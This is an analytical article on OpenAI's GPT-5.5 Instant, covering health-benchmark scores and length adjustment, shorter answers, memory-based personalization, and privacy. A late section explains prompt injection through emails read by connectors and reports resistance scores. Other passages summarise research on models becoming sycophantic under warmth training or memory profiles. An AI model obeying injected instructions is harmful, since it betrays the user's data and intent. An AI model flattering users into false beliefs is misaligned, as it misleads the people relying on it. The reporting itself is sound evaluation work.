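Longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so a model gains points by adding every possible cause, warning and follow-up step, even if a worried reader struggles to find the advice that matters. In the scores OpenAI published in April, for example, the slower GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score of five models, at 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. After adjustment for length, it had the lowest score, at 50.9.

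OpenAI estimated the effect by running several models at different levels of wordiness and measuring how their scores changed. It then set a rate for each test:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − rate × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

The length adjustment is largest for HealthBench Hard, at 3.92 points per 500 characters, followed by 2.99 for the full HealthBench, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 40.7 on HealthBench Professional before the adjustment, with answers averaging 2,775 characters. That is 775 over the 2,000-character baseline, so it loses 1.47 × 775/500, or about 2.3 points, which leaves 38.4.

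The length adjustment adds points to answers below 2,000 characters. GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1,724 characters on HealthBench, so the adjustment raised its score from 47.9 to 49.6. GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers and gained less, which reduced its lead from 3.0 points to 1.8. By OpenAI's estimate, then, about 40% of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

The adjustment is fair on average but crude for individual answers. It deducts as much for a paragraph explaining when to go to hospital as for a paragraph of padding, although the useful paragraph should regain those points by meeting the criteria.

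### The announcement of 18 June

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant performed "at a level comparable to our frontier Thinking models" on the company's most challenging health evaluations. Free users had access to the Instant model, so OpenAI presented this as bringing its best medical answers to everyone. It said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure was at least five months old, since eWeek's *OpenAI Offers Medical Assistance With ChatGPT Health Launch* (2026) had used it in January. By 23 July OpenAI put the number at more than 300 million.

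A network of more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 examples of models' answers by June, and OpenAI's researchers turned their comments into grading criteria. OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 answers in all.

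The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs, overlooked local healthcare conditions or failed to ask for needed information. The older model in OpenAI's chart was GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, so the chart shows progress over much more than the two months since GPT-5.3 Instant.

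On HealthBench Professional, however, the doctors scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant, 43.7 to 38.4. The two results are compatible because HealthBench Professional concentrates on difficult clinical work, while the June comparison used representative health conversations, where a patient, complete written explanation matters a lot. Physicians rarely write such explanations at work. OpenAI does not say whether it controlled for length or hid from the panel which answers came from a machine.

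OpenAI also reported that the share of health answers its automatic monitors flagged for at least one possible factual problem fell 71% over two months. The figure counts answers rather than individual statements, and a flag is not a confirmed error, although The Decoder described the result as a fall in incorrect health statements. The two months began in mid-April, when GPT-5.3 Instant was still the default, so they include the switch to GPT-5.5 Instant. The figure is valuable because it measures real use rather than chosen test prompts, but OpenAI gave no starting rate. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* noted that OpenAI had published none of the June results for outside review.

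### Which version the claim describes

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in late May and again about a week after the June announcement. The claim in the announcement could refer to either the 5 May version or the late-May update, as OpenAI's label for the model, "released May 2026", fits both.

The late-May update seems unlikely to have caused a large medical improvement. OpenAI said in its release notes that the update made answers easier to read, more natural and less often too long, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. Shorter answers alone could not have raised the HealthBench Professional score by much. If the update had cut the average answer from 2,775 characters to 2,000 without losing any content that earned points, the adjusted score would have risen by only 2.3.

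### Parity in June and the gap in August

On 6 August OpenAI published health scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. The table lists them beside the April scores of the Thinking models that OpenAI used for comparison in June. All the scores are adjusted for length at the same rates.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
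|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Sol's 15.6-point lead on HealthBench Professional does not by itself contradict the June claim, because OpenAI had not yet released Sol. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 23 July, restated the claim more carefully, saying that GPT-5.5 Instant had been comparable to OpenAI's Thinking models "at the time of evaluation".

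The April scores are a bigger problem for OpenAI's claim of parity, which it made after publishing them. GPT-5.5 Instant trailed both older Thinking models on all four tests. On HealthBench Professional, it scored 9.7 points below GPT-5.4 Thinking and 13.4 below GPT-5.5 Thinking.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI averaged several tests. Beside its chart, it claimed similar performance on "an aggregate of health evaluations, including HealthBench Professional", without listing the others. But GPT-5.5 Instant scored an average of 7.0 points lower than GPT-5.5 Thinking on the four published tests. If OpenAI's average included all four, GPT-5.5 Instant must have scored higher than GPT-5.5 Thinking on the unnamed tests to make up the difference.

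OpenAI may also have run the models under different conditions in June. Conditions can change these scores a lot. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 in the April system card but 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. Luna's July version scored 55.7 and its August version 44.1. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, and if it did the same for the health tests, less reasoning could account for much of Luna's drop. A Thinking model on a low setting might also have scored close to GPT-5.5 Instant. But The Decoder reported that Instant matched the most expensive Thinking models at a fraction of the cost, which counts against this explanation.

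A third possibility is that the late-May update improved the model's medical answers more than the release notes suggested. The August scores can't show whether it did, because OpenAI almost certainly copied GPT-5.5 Instant's launch results instead of testing the updated model. The August figures match those from May exactly, including the average number of characters per answer. The 15.6-point gap is therefore between Sol and the version of 5 May, not the version that Sol replaced.

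OpenAI's documents do not settle which explanation is right, but they limit what the June claim can mean. If GPT-5.5 Instant had matched GPT-5.5 Thinking's 51.8 on HealthBench Professional, it would have beaten the August version of Luna, which OpenAI presented as an improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant. Parity is more believable for everyday health questions, where the published gaps were smaller, than for HealthBench Professional's difficult clinical tasks.

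## Shorter answers and a changed tone

OpenAI used "clearer" to mean shorter answers with less formatting, fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and fewer emojis. In a post on X on 5 May, which ForkLog reproduced, it described the model as "more concise, which we heard you wanted" and promised a warmer tone. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the March release had worked on tone, while this one concentrated on length. OpenAI's only figures for the change, 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines, come from a single pair of answers.

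### The question about a talkative coworker

OpenAI gave the two percentages in a comment on a pair of published replies, one from GPT-5.3 Instant and one from GPT-5.5 Instant, to the prompt "how do i tell my coworker to quit yapping all the time". Some of the press applied them to the model in general. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's New Default Model*, for example, said that the model used roughly 30.2% fewer words to make the same point. Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* was more careful, saying that the reduction applied "in certain scenarios". Its reviewer said this matched her experience but gave no counts.

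The shorter of the two published replies has 29.2% fewer lines of text than the other (17 versus 24), but about 35% fewer words (about 165 versus 252). OpenAI may have counted words differently or measured a slightly different version of the text.

In another pair of replies from the same announcement, about where to try tea in San Francisco, the length fell much less, from about 229 words to about 205, or about 10%. OpenAI didn't publish an average for ordinary conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell which pair is more typical.

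### What the shorter reply left out

Both replies to the coworker question suggest five things to say. The table shows where the words went, counted from the published text.

| Part of the reply | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 37 words | 35 words |
| Headings and labels for the five suggestions | 36 | 15 |
| The suggested lines themselves | 84 | 65 |
| A comment after each suggestion | 35 | 0 |
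| What not to do | 32 | 0 |
| General advice | 0 | 27 |
| Ending | 28 | 23 |
| Total | 252 | 165 |

Most of the comments were unnecessary. For example, after suggesting "I'm heads-down this afternoon, so I might be slow to chat", GPT-5.3 Instant explained that this reduces interruptions before they start, which was already clear. GPT-5.5 Instant also replaced numbered headings such as "The preemptive defense" with short labels such as "Gentle", and dropped the smiling emoji from the opening line. In OpenAI's algebra example, too, the older model's reply has a pointing-hand emoji and the newer one's has none.

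The section on what not to do was more useful. It advised against telling the coworker "you talk too much", over-explaining or apologising a lot, and relying on hints. GPT-5.5 Instant covered the first point by recommending that the user talk about their own time, not the other person's personality, and partly covered the third by advising them to interrupt earlier. It left out the warning about apologising. OpenAI conceded that the older reply was more complete, especially in this section, but thought it had too much structure for a casual question.

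One of the new suggestions is also weaker than the old one. For a coworker who keeps interrupting, GPT-5.3 Instant suggested asking to keep chats shorter during the day, which addresses the habit. GPT-5.5 Instant labelled its version "Repeated offender" but suggested saying "I'm trying to stay heads-down today", which addresses only that day's interruptions. It did add a line for meetings, which the older reply didn't cover.

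GPT-5.3 Instant's answer ended with a question about what the coworker was like and an offer to tailor a line. The offer began "If you want", the kind of ending OpenAI had tried to reduce in March. The question was useful here because the coworker might be the user's boss, and "I'm gonna stop you there" is riskier to say to a boss than to a colleague. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer ended instead with a remark that chronic yappers usually act from "momentum, not malice". The remark suits the informal tone of the user's question, but it is almost as long as the offer and gives the user less to act on.

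On balance, the shorter reply is better for someone who wants a sentence to use that afternoon. But it does lose some substance, so OpenAI's phrase "without losing substance" was a little too strong, even for an example OpenAI chose.

### Longer answers to health questions

On HealthBench, by contrast, the average answer grew from 1,724 characters with GPT-5.3 Instant to 1,922 with GPT-5.5 Instant, and from 1,693 to 1,794 on the harder subset. These averages cover thousands of conversations, so they are much stronger evidence about length than two or three chosen examples.

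Both results can be true if the model fits the length of its answers to the task. Someone annoyed by a coworker needs one usable sentence, but someone with chest pain may need to know which symptoms are dangerous, how soon to get help and what to tell the doctor. Leaving out any of these could do harm. The health scores rose even after OpenAI adjusted for length, so the extra text in those answers was probably not all padding.

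The answers a user receives could therefore get shorter overall while the health answers among them got longer. Suppose someone asks nine casual questions and one about health. If each casual answer shrinks from 1,500 characters to 1,050, and the health answer grows by as much as the HealthBench average did, the total length falls about 25%, from 15,224 characters to 11,372.

According to figures in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.2 Instant's HealthBench answers averaged 2,145 characters. GPT-5.3 Instant cut that length by about 20% in March, and GPT-5.5 Instant restored almost half of the cut. Users could reasonably find GPT-5.5 Instant's health answers short or long, depending on whether they were used to the winter's models or the March model.

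In its release notes for the 28 May update, OpenAI promised shorter answers and fewer "bullet-heavy" ones, but gave no word counts. OpenAI apparently thought the launch version still wrote too much in some cases.

Users disagreed about whether the shorter answers were an improvement. The reviewer at Tom's Guide found that the launch version gave quick feedback without turning it into "a mini essay" and still went into depth when she wanted it. In *GPT-5.5 Behavior Feedback* (2026), a 6 June post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user welcomed a drop in hallucinations but complained that answers to complex tasks sometimes lacked necessary detail. The post doesn't specify the Instant model, so it is only weak evidence about the default.

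### The update of 24 June

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant again on 24 June, according to *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) by Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks changes to apps. This time, Hall reported in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here*, OpenAI advertised the model as "much more fun to talk to". Paying users got the new version first, and free users were due to get it the next day, which may be why LLMBase dates the June version to 25 June.

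The release notes say little about fun. They mostly describe a model that follows a conversation better, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* and Engadget's *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*. OpenAI listed these changes:

- The model was better at identifying the goal behind a question and at carrying context from one message to the next.
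- It gave more complete answers to requests with several conditions.
- It adapted when a user clarified a request or objected to an answer, where earlier it might have repeated itself.
- It made better use of the user's location, and combined recommendations, business details and images more coherently in answers about shopping and local places.
- Its formatting was more natural, so that answers felt "less templated".

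For example, a user might ask for a restaurant near their hotel that is open on Monday, serves vegetarian food and can seat eight. A recommendation that misses one of these conditions is useless, even if the tone is pleasant. If the user then says the place is too expensive, the model should look for a cheaper one that still meets all four conditions.

OpenAI gave no test scores for these conversational changes. In their coverage on the day, Engadget, The Decoder and Hall all described the update from OpenAI's statements and reported no trials of their own. Android Authority's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* added a commercial reason for the change. Many people never switch from the default model, so a more enjoyable one could help OpenAI keep its customers.

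OpenAI also had unhappy users to win back. It had retired GPT-4o in February, and Digital Today reported that some people missed its lively manner and had thought of it as a friend or adviser. Later models flattered users less, but some people found them rigid.

OpenAI promises that the model will adapt when a user objects, but its description doesn't distinguish between objections that are right and those that are wrong. The model should change its answer if the user is right, but if the user is wrong about a drug dose, for example, it should explain why and keep its answer. A model that gave way in both cases would repeat the sycophancy of the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

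### Research on length and warmth

Chatbots write long answers partly because people tend to choose them. Developers often train a model on people's choices between two answers, so if people favour the longer one, the model learns to write more. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) analysed votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Length affected the votes more than any other style feature measured, including headings, lists and bold text.

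Longer answers can also make people trust a model too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. This is an argument for OpenAI's change, since shorter answers give readers less reason to treat length as a sign of accuracy.

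But asking a model for short answers can make it less accurate. The testing company Giskard reported in *Good Answers Are Not Necessarily Factual Answers* (2025) that instructions to answer briefly lowered some models' resistance to hallucination by up to 20%. Giskard attributed the drop to the extra words needed to correct a false assumption. If someone asks for a one-line explanation of why Japan won the Second World War, an invented reason fits more easily than a correction and the real history.

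This finding may not apply to GPT-5.5 Instant. Giskard told existing models to be brief, whereas OpenAI trained a new model to write more concisely, and its rate of false claims fell. Giskard's result is more likely to apply when a user adds "keep it short" to a question that contains a mistake.

Research on warmth gives more cause for concern. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer replies. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly if the user said they were sad.

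The researchers also trained some of the models to be colder, and this didn't cause a similar loss of accuracy, so the problem seems to come from warmth itself and not just from further training. One likely reason is that people often put kindness ahead of bluntness in the writing that models learn from, so a model trained to comfort people may also learn to avoid contradicting them.

People may not notice the harm, because they like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less willing to repair the relationship. A company that judged a default model by how much people enjoyed it could make the model worse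 without getting any complaints.

None of these studies tested GPT-5.5 Instant. Its lower rate of false claims at launch suggests that a developer can improve accuracy while keeping a friendly tone, if it trains for both. OpenAI promoted the June update as more fun but published no new hallucination rate with the announcement, so whether accuracy also changed is unknown.

### The bicycle ride

In August OpenAI used GPT-5.5 Instant as the example of a model that wrote too much. In that example, a user asked whether they could cycle from San Francisco's Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked, then added that they would leave around 5:30.

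GPT-5.5 Instant answered "Probably yes" and continued for about 176 words. It listed rain, wind and temperature in bullet points, then warned about coastal mist, cotton shirts and rip currents. After the second message it wrote another 165 words, which again covered rain, temperature, wind and fog. It also split the route into two stages and gave a prediction for each. Very little of this was new, and it repeated the advice to take a light wind layer.

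GPT-5.6 Sol used about 70 words for the first reply and 50 for the second. The first reply said that the rider should stay dry, named the headwind as the bigger problem and recommended a wind layer. The second gave the evening forecast and repeated the jacket advice. Together the replies used about 65% fewer words, although GPT-5.6 Sol also displayed a weather panel that could show some of the detail.

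OpenAI preferred Sol's version because it "answers the real question first" and doesn't repeat the full forecast. The second reason is more convincing, since GPT-5.5 Instant also began with the answer. Sol left out the mist, which was the one thing likely to make the rider damp. It also left out the official warning about dangerous surf, which would matter to someone who planned to swim, but the user had asked only about the ride.

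Sol's first reply also ended with an offer to watch the forecast and send an alert if rain appeared, and the question "Want me to?" OpenAI had spent months cutting follow-up questions from its Instant models, but this question introduced a service the user might not have known about.

OpenAI doesn't say which version of GPT-5.5 Instant wrote the longer replies. If it was the June version, the model could still repeat itself when a user added a detail, and turn a casual question into a list, after the update.

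## Personalization from past chats, files and Gmail

Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question can get different answers because ChatGPT can give the model information about each of them. OpenAI published one pair of answers to illustrate how much better GPT-5.5 Instant used this information than GPT-5.3 Instant, but it published no scores comparing the models on personalization.

### What ChatGPT stores

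The model's parameters are the same for every user, so ChatGPT has to store personal information separately and add some of it to the model's input. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, this information can come from saved memories, past chats, files in the user's ChatGPT library, and connectors, which are links to outside accounts such as Gmail. It can also come from custom instructions, in which the user tells ChatGPT how to respond.

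Saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, are short notes, for example that the user is a vegetarian. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), ChatGPT at first wrote them only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. The notes also went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out useful details from past chats whether or not the user asked ChatGPT to remember them. This process does not keep every detail, so OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends a saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

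On 4 June 2026, a month after GPT-5.5 Instant came out, OpenAI began to release a new version of dreaming, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. The new version keeps a summary of the user and updates it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI gave an example of the problem with outdated memories, in which a user who has returned home from Singapore asks for takeaway food that is still open and ChatGPT suggests 24-hour restaurants in Singapore.

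Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's scores for the memory system. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. Despite these large gains, the system still failed to follow a user's preferences about 29% of the time, so someone with a nut allergy is safer mentioning it again when asking for a recipe.

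The scores measure ChatGPT's memory, not GPT-5.5 Instant alone. A user who noticed better personalization in June could not easily tell whether it came from the model or the memory system.

### How personal information gets into an answer

OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for personal context when this is likely to improve the response, so it does not search a user's history for every reply. It can give the boiling point of water without knowing anything about the user, but it can better answer "What should I have for lunch?" if it finds that the user likes Thai food.

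If the model determines that personal context would help, ChatGPT searches the available sources and adds what it finds to the conversation, as it does with web results. The model can also put personal details into a web search, for example by adding the user's city and diet to a restaurant search. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant searched past conversations faster and was better at deciding when to personalize.

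OpenAI has not published how the search ranks past chats. Similar systems commonly compare the meaning of a request with that of stored passages and return the closest matches. This can go wrong if a user once planned a vegan dinner for a friend, because a new question about dinner can bring up that chat even though it describes the friend's diet.

The model can also personalize when it shouldn't. Someone who once asked about a divorce may not want it mentioned in a conversation about holidays. OpenAI's three memory scores measure whether ChatGPT uses personal information correctly when a question calls for it, but not how often it brings up something irrelevant or unwelcome.

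### The tea-shop example

In OpenAI's example, a user in San Francisco asked, "What new tea place should I try?" GPT-5.3 Instant suggested five places, including the large Chinese chain Heytea and a boba shop in Chinatown, then added two more for a "true tea nerd experience". Most of the list would have suited almost any tea drinker in the city.

GPT-5.5 Instant began with "Since you already hit Asha Tea House pretty often" and added that the user seemed to prefer Taiwanese and high-mountain teas to sugary boba. It suggested four places and related each to those tastes. It called its top pick, Ceré Tea, the "next step after Asha" and a good place to work on a laptop or relax after climbing. It finished by recommending Ceré as a new regular spot and Song Tea & Ceramics for a special visit.

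The second answer is more useful because "new" depends on where the person has already been. Someone who often visits Asha doesn't need it recommended, and someone who avoids sugary drinks has little use for a boba shop. Neither fact could be inferred from the question.

OpenAI credited the older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, only with having the user's location, San Francisco. But that model also recommended one place as somewhere to "sit and decompress after climbing". The question didn't mention climbing, so the model seems to have had other personal information too. It only mentioned climbing when describing a suggestion, while GPT-5.5 Instant used the person's taste in tea to choose the shops.

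Personalization also narrowed the answer. All four suggestions are based on what the user already likes, which is a drawback if they wanted a change. They depend on the same few guesses about the user's taste, so a wrong guess would have made the whole list a poor fit.

### Which users got it, and when

OpenAI rolled out the stronger personalization more slowly than the model itself, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, with mobile to follow. By 27 May it was reaching subscribers on the cheaper Go plan, according to an update in the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement.

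Free users began to get it on 9 June, five weeks after the model's release, but with only "a reduced set of past chats". OpenAI did not say how many chats that was or how ChatGPT chose them. Cost is a likely reason for the limit, since OpenAI had to cut the computing power used by the new version of dreaming by a factor of about five before it could offer that version to free users. The free plan's smaller context window also left less room for old conversations.

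### Memory sources

Memory sources work with all ChatGPT models. They build on a change from January 2026, when ChatGPT began listing the past chats it used to answer a question, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reported.

When ChatGPT personalizes an answer, a "Sources" label may appear below it. The user can open it to see a past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or email that contributed. Depending on the source, they can correct or delete it, open the original, or mark it as relevant or not relevant. In the tea example, the user might find an old chat about Asha Tea House and delete it.

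OpenAI warned that the display may not show every factor that shaped an answer. For example, ChatGPT might list only the most relevant of the past chats it searched and used. If two chats mention the same medical condition and the display shows only one, deleting that chat leaves the information in the other.

If a user shares a conversation through a link, other people can't see its memory sources, but they can still read the answer, which may contain the same information. Anyone with a link to the tea conversation would learn which tea shop the user often visits.

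The controls for removing information overlap, and none of them removes everything. The table gives OpenAI's rules as of autumn 2026, according to its Memory help page and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a past chat | OpenAI schedules the chat for deletion within 30 days | Any separate saved memory that came from it |
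| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less | The original chat, file or email |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memories |
| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT loses access to the account | Chats and memories that already contain information from emails |

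On 12 June OpenAI also added a "Delete and turn off memory" option, which removes everything shown in the memory summary (OpenAI, 2026, ChatGPT release notes). The option doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

### Temporary chats

While GPT-5.5 Instant was the default, temporary chats did not use existing memories or create new ones. Users could open one to ask a question they didn't want ChatGPT to remember, such as one about a friend's illness, or to see how the model answered without personal context.

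OpenAI changed temporary chats at the end of August 2026, after GPT-5.6 models had replaced GPT-5.5 Instant (Zahn, *ChatGPT*, 2026). Before sending the first message, a user now chooses between "Personalized", which can draw on existing memories, and "Unpersonalized", which does not. Neither option creates memories, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

For safety reasons, OpenAI can store a temporary chat for as long as 30 days, but it does not train models on the chat. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and OpenAI may then use it for memory and training if the account's settings allow.

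### Privacy

Axios also objected that not everyone wants a chatbot with a persistent memory, and that connecting outside accounts puts more personal and work information at risk. A mailbox can contain bank statements, medical letters and messages from people who never agreed to let ChatGPT read them.

ChatGPT requests broad permission for Gmail. Notebookcheck found in August 2026 that it covers reading, composing and sending email, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. ChatGPT needs far less access than this to personalize a recommendation, but some of its other features do need it, such as sending emails from a chat, which OpenAI made available to paying users in June.

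ChatGPT's memories can contain sensitive material. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed a set of ChatGPT memories and found that 28% included personal data as defined by EU data protection law, and 52% included psychological information about the user. Most of the memories (84%) were based directly on what users had said.

The researchers also trained open-weight models to imitate how ChatGPT extracts memories. They concluded that creating memories from every message would reveal even more sensitive information. The study predates OpenAI's June update, which relies less on explicit requests to remember something, so the study's percentages may not apply to the newer system.

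As a partial remedy, the researchers trained models to reword questions so they revealed less about the person asking. Over 94% of the reworded questions no longer linked the user to the sensitive information, and they kept the original meaning. ChatGPT users can do the same by hand, for instance by asking about a drug's side effects without saying that they take it.

OpenAI's rules on training are stricter for Gmail than for ordinary chats. On personal accounts, it may train models on chats and remembered information if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It does not train its general models on data taken directly from Google accounts, or use that data to target advertising, but OpenAI lists three exceptions:

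- The user submits the conversation as feedback, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
- The user copies, pastes or uploads the data into ChatGPT by hand.
- ChatGPT includes the data in its response.

The last exception covers a lot, because an answer based on an email will often repeat part of it. If someone asks when their flight leaves and ChatGPT replies with the time and booking number, those details become part of a response. OpenAI says that if the training setting is off, it won't train on data from connected apps, even when that data appears in a chat.

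The rules for rated answers are less clear. On its general page about training, OpenAI says that if a person who has opted out rates an answer, it may still train on the entire conversation. On its page about Google data, OpenAI promises not to use app data when the setting is off, but doesn't say whether this applies to rated chats. It is safest to turn the setting off and avoid rating answers that contain private email.

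According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also send a connected app relevant parts of the conversation, existing memories where permitted, and technical details such as the user's IP address and approximate location. The app's provider handles this data under its own privacy policy, so deleting the chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete the provider's copy.

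OpenAI's controls work reasonably well for someone who decides in advance what to share. Removing a fact later is harder, because OpenAI's instructions list five places to check: the memory summary, saved memories, past chats, library files and connected apps. Even with memory off, OpenAI can still use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, which it treats as a safety measure separate from personalization.

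### Hostile instructions in connected data

A language model reads the user's request and the contents of an email as text in the same context window. Someone can exploit this by sending an email with instructions for the model, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It's a particular risk for connectors because anyone who knows a person's address can email them.

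OpenAI tested its Instant models against known attacks that put hostile instructions in the data a connector returns. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.561 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.990 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.992 |

The big improvement came with GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.002 higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, which is too small a gain to mean much, so OpenAI's description of it as comparable to its predecessors is fair. OpenAI did not publish the number of attacks in the test. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, GPT-5.5 Instant failed to resist about 8 in 1,000.

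At a failure rate of 0.8% per email, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks would work is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%, if attacks succeed independently. Real attacks are not independent, because a model that resists one version will often resist similar ones, so the true figure could be much lower.

More importantly, the score of 0.992 covers only known attacks. OpenAI can train a model to resist attacks it has already seen, but an attacker can try the model repeatedly and look for new ones. The score doesn't show how well the model would resist these new attacks.

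OpenAI also limits the damage a successful attack can do. On 4 June it made Lockdown Mode available to all logged-in users. This optional setting restricts ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services, so a misled model has fewer ways to send private data elsewhere. It disables live web browsing and several other features, which makes it impractical for most people to leave on. According to OpenAI, from 18 June users could also set ChatGPT to ask every time before using a connected app, or only before making changes. When a user asks ChatGPT to email someone, it writes a draft and leaves the user to send it.

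### Whether memory makes models too agreeable

A model with information about a user's opinions and habits might use it to please that user. For example, if a user describes an argument with a flatmate, a model with notes on how considerate the user tries to be may be less likely to say the user was wrong.

The most direct test is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot in place of their usual one for about two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each on subjects from coursework to personal finance. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer at fault.

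Each model answered with no personal context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations. GPT-4o graded the answers, counting one as overly agreeable if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its grades matched the majority view of three people on 81.5% of 300 sampled answers.

| Model | Overly agreeable answers, no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
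|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are estimates from a regression. By these estimates, a memory profile could raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of overly agreeable answers from about 30% to 75%. On three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may matter more than the information in the profile.

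Long conversations raised the rate even when they had nothing to do with the students, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models apparently become more agreeable after any long conversation, whether or not it contains personal information.

The result for GPT 5.1, the closest of the five models to GPT-5.5 Instant, suggests that a developer can give a model memory without making it more agreeable. Even without context, though, GPT 5.1 failed to point out any fault in 41% of its answers. The result may not apply to GPT-5.5 Instant, because the researchers used their own memory profiles rather than ChatGPT's and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant six months after GPT 5.1. Neither the system card nor the announcement reports a similar test of GPT-5.5 Instant with memory on and off.

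A model can also agree with users by slanting its explanations toward their views. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, and had the students rate how closely the answers matched their politics. Personal context alone made no significant difference. But when a model could accurately infer a student's views from the conversations, its answers moved toward those views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Students might prefer such explanations but learn less from them.

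### Whether memory makes people rely on a model more

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the link between personalization and reliance as understudied. Later that year, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a large experiment on it in *Tailored to you* (2026). For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of the earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a long questionnaire.

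On the last day, participants listed unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. Some suggestions were impossible, and the researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on listing plausible uses. People who accepted impossible suggestions were relying on the AI too much. Neither form of personalization significantly changed how many of these suggestions they accepted.

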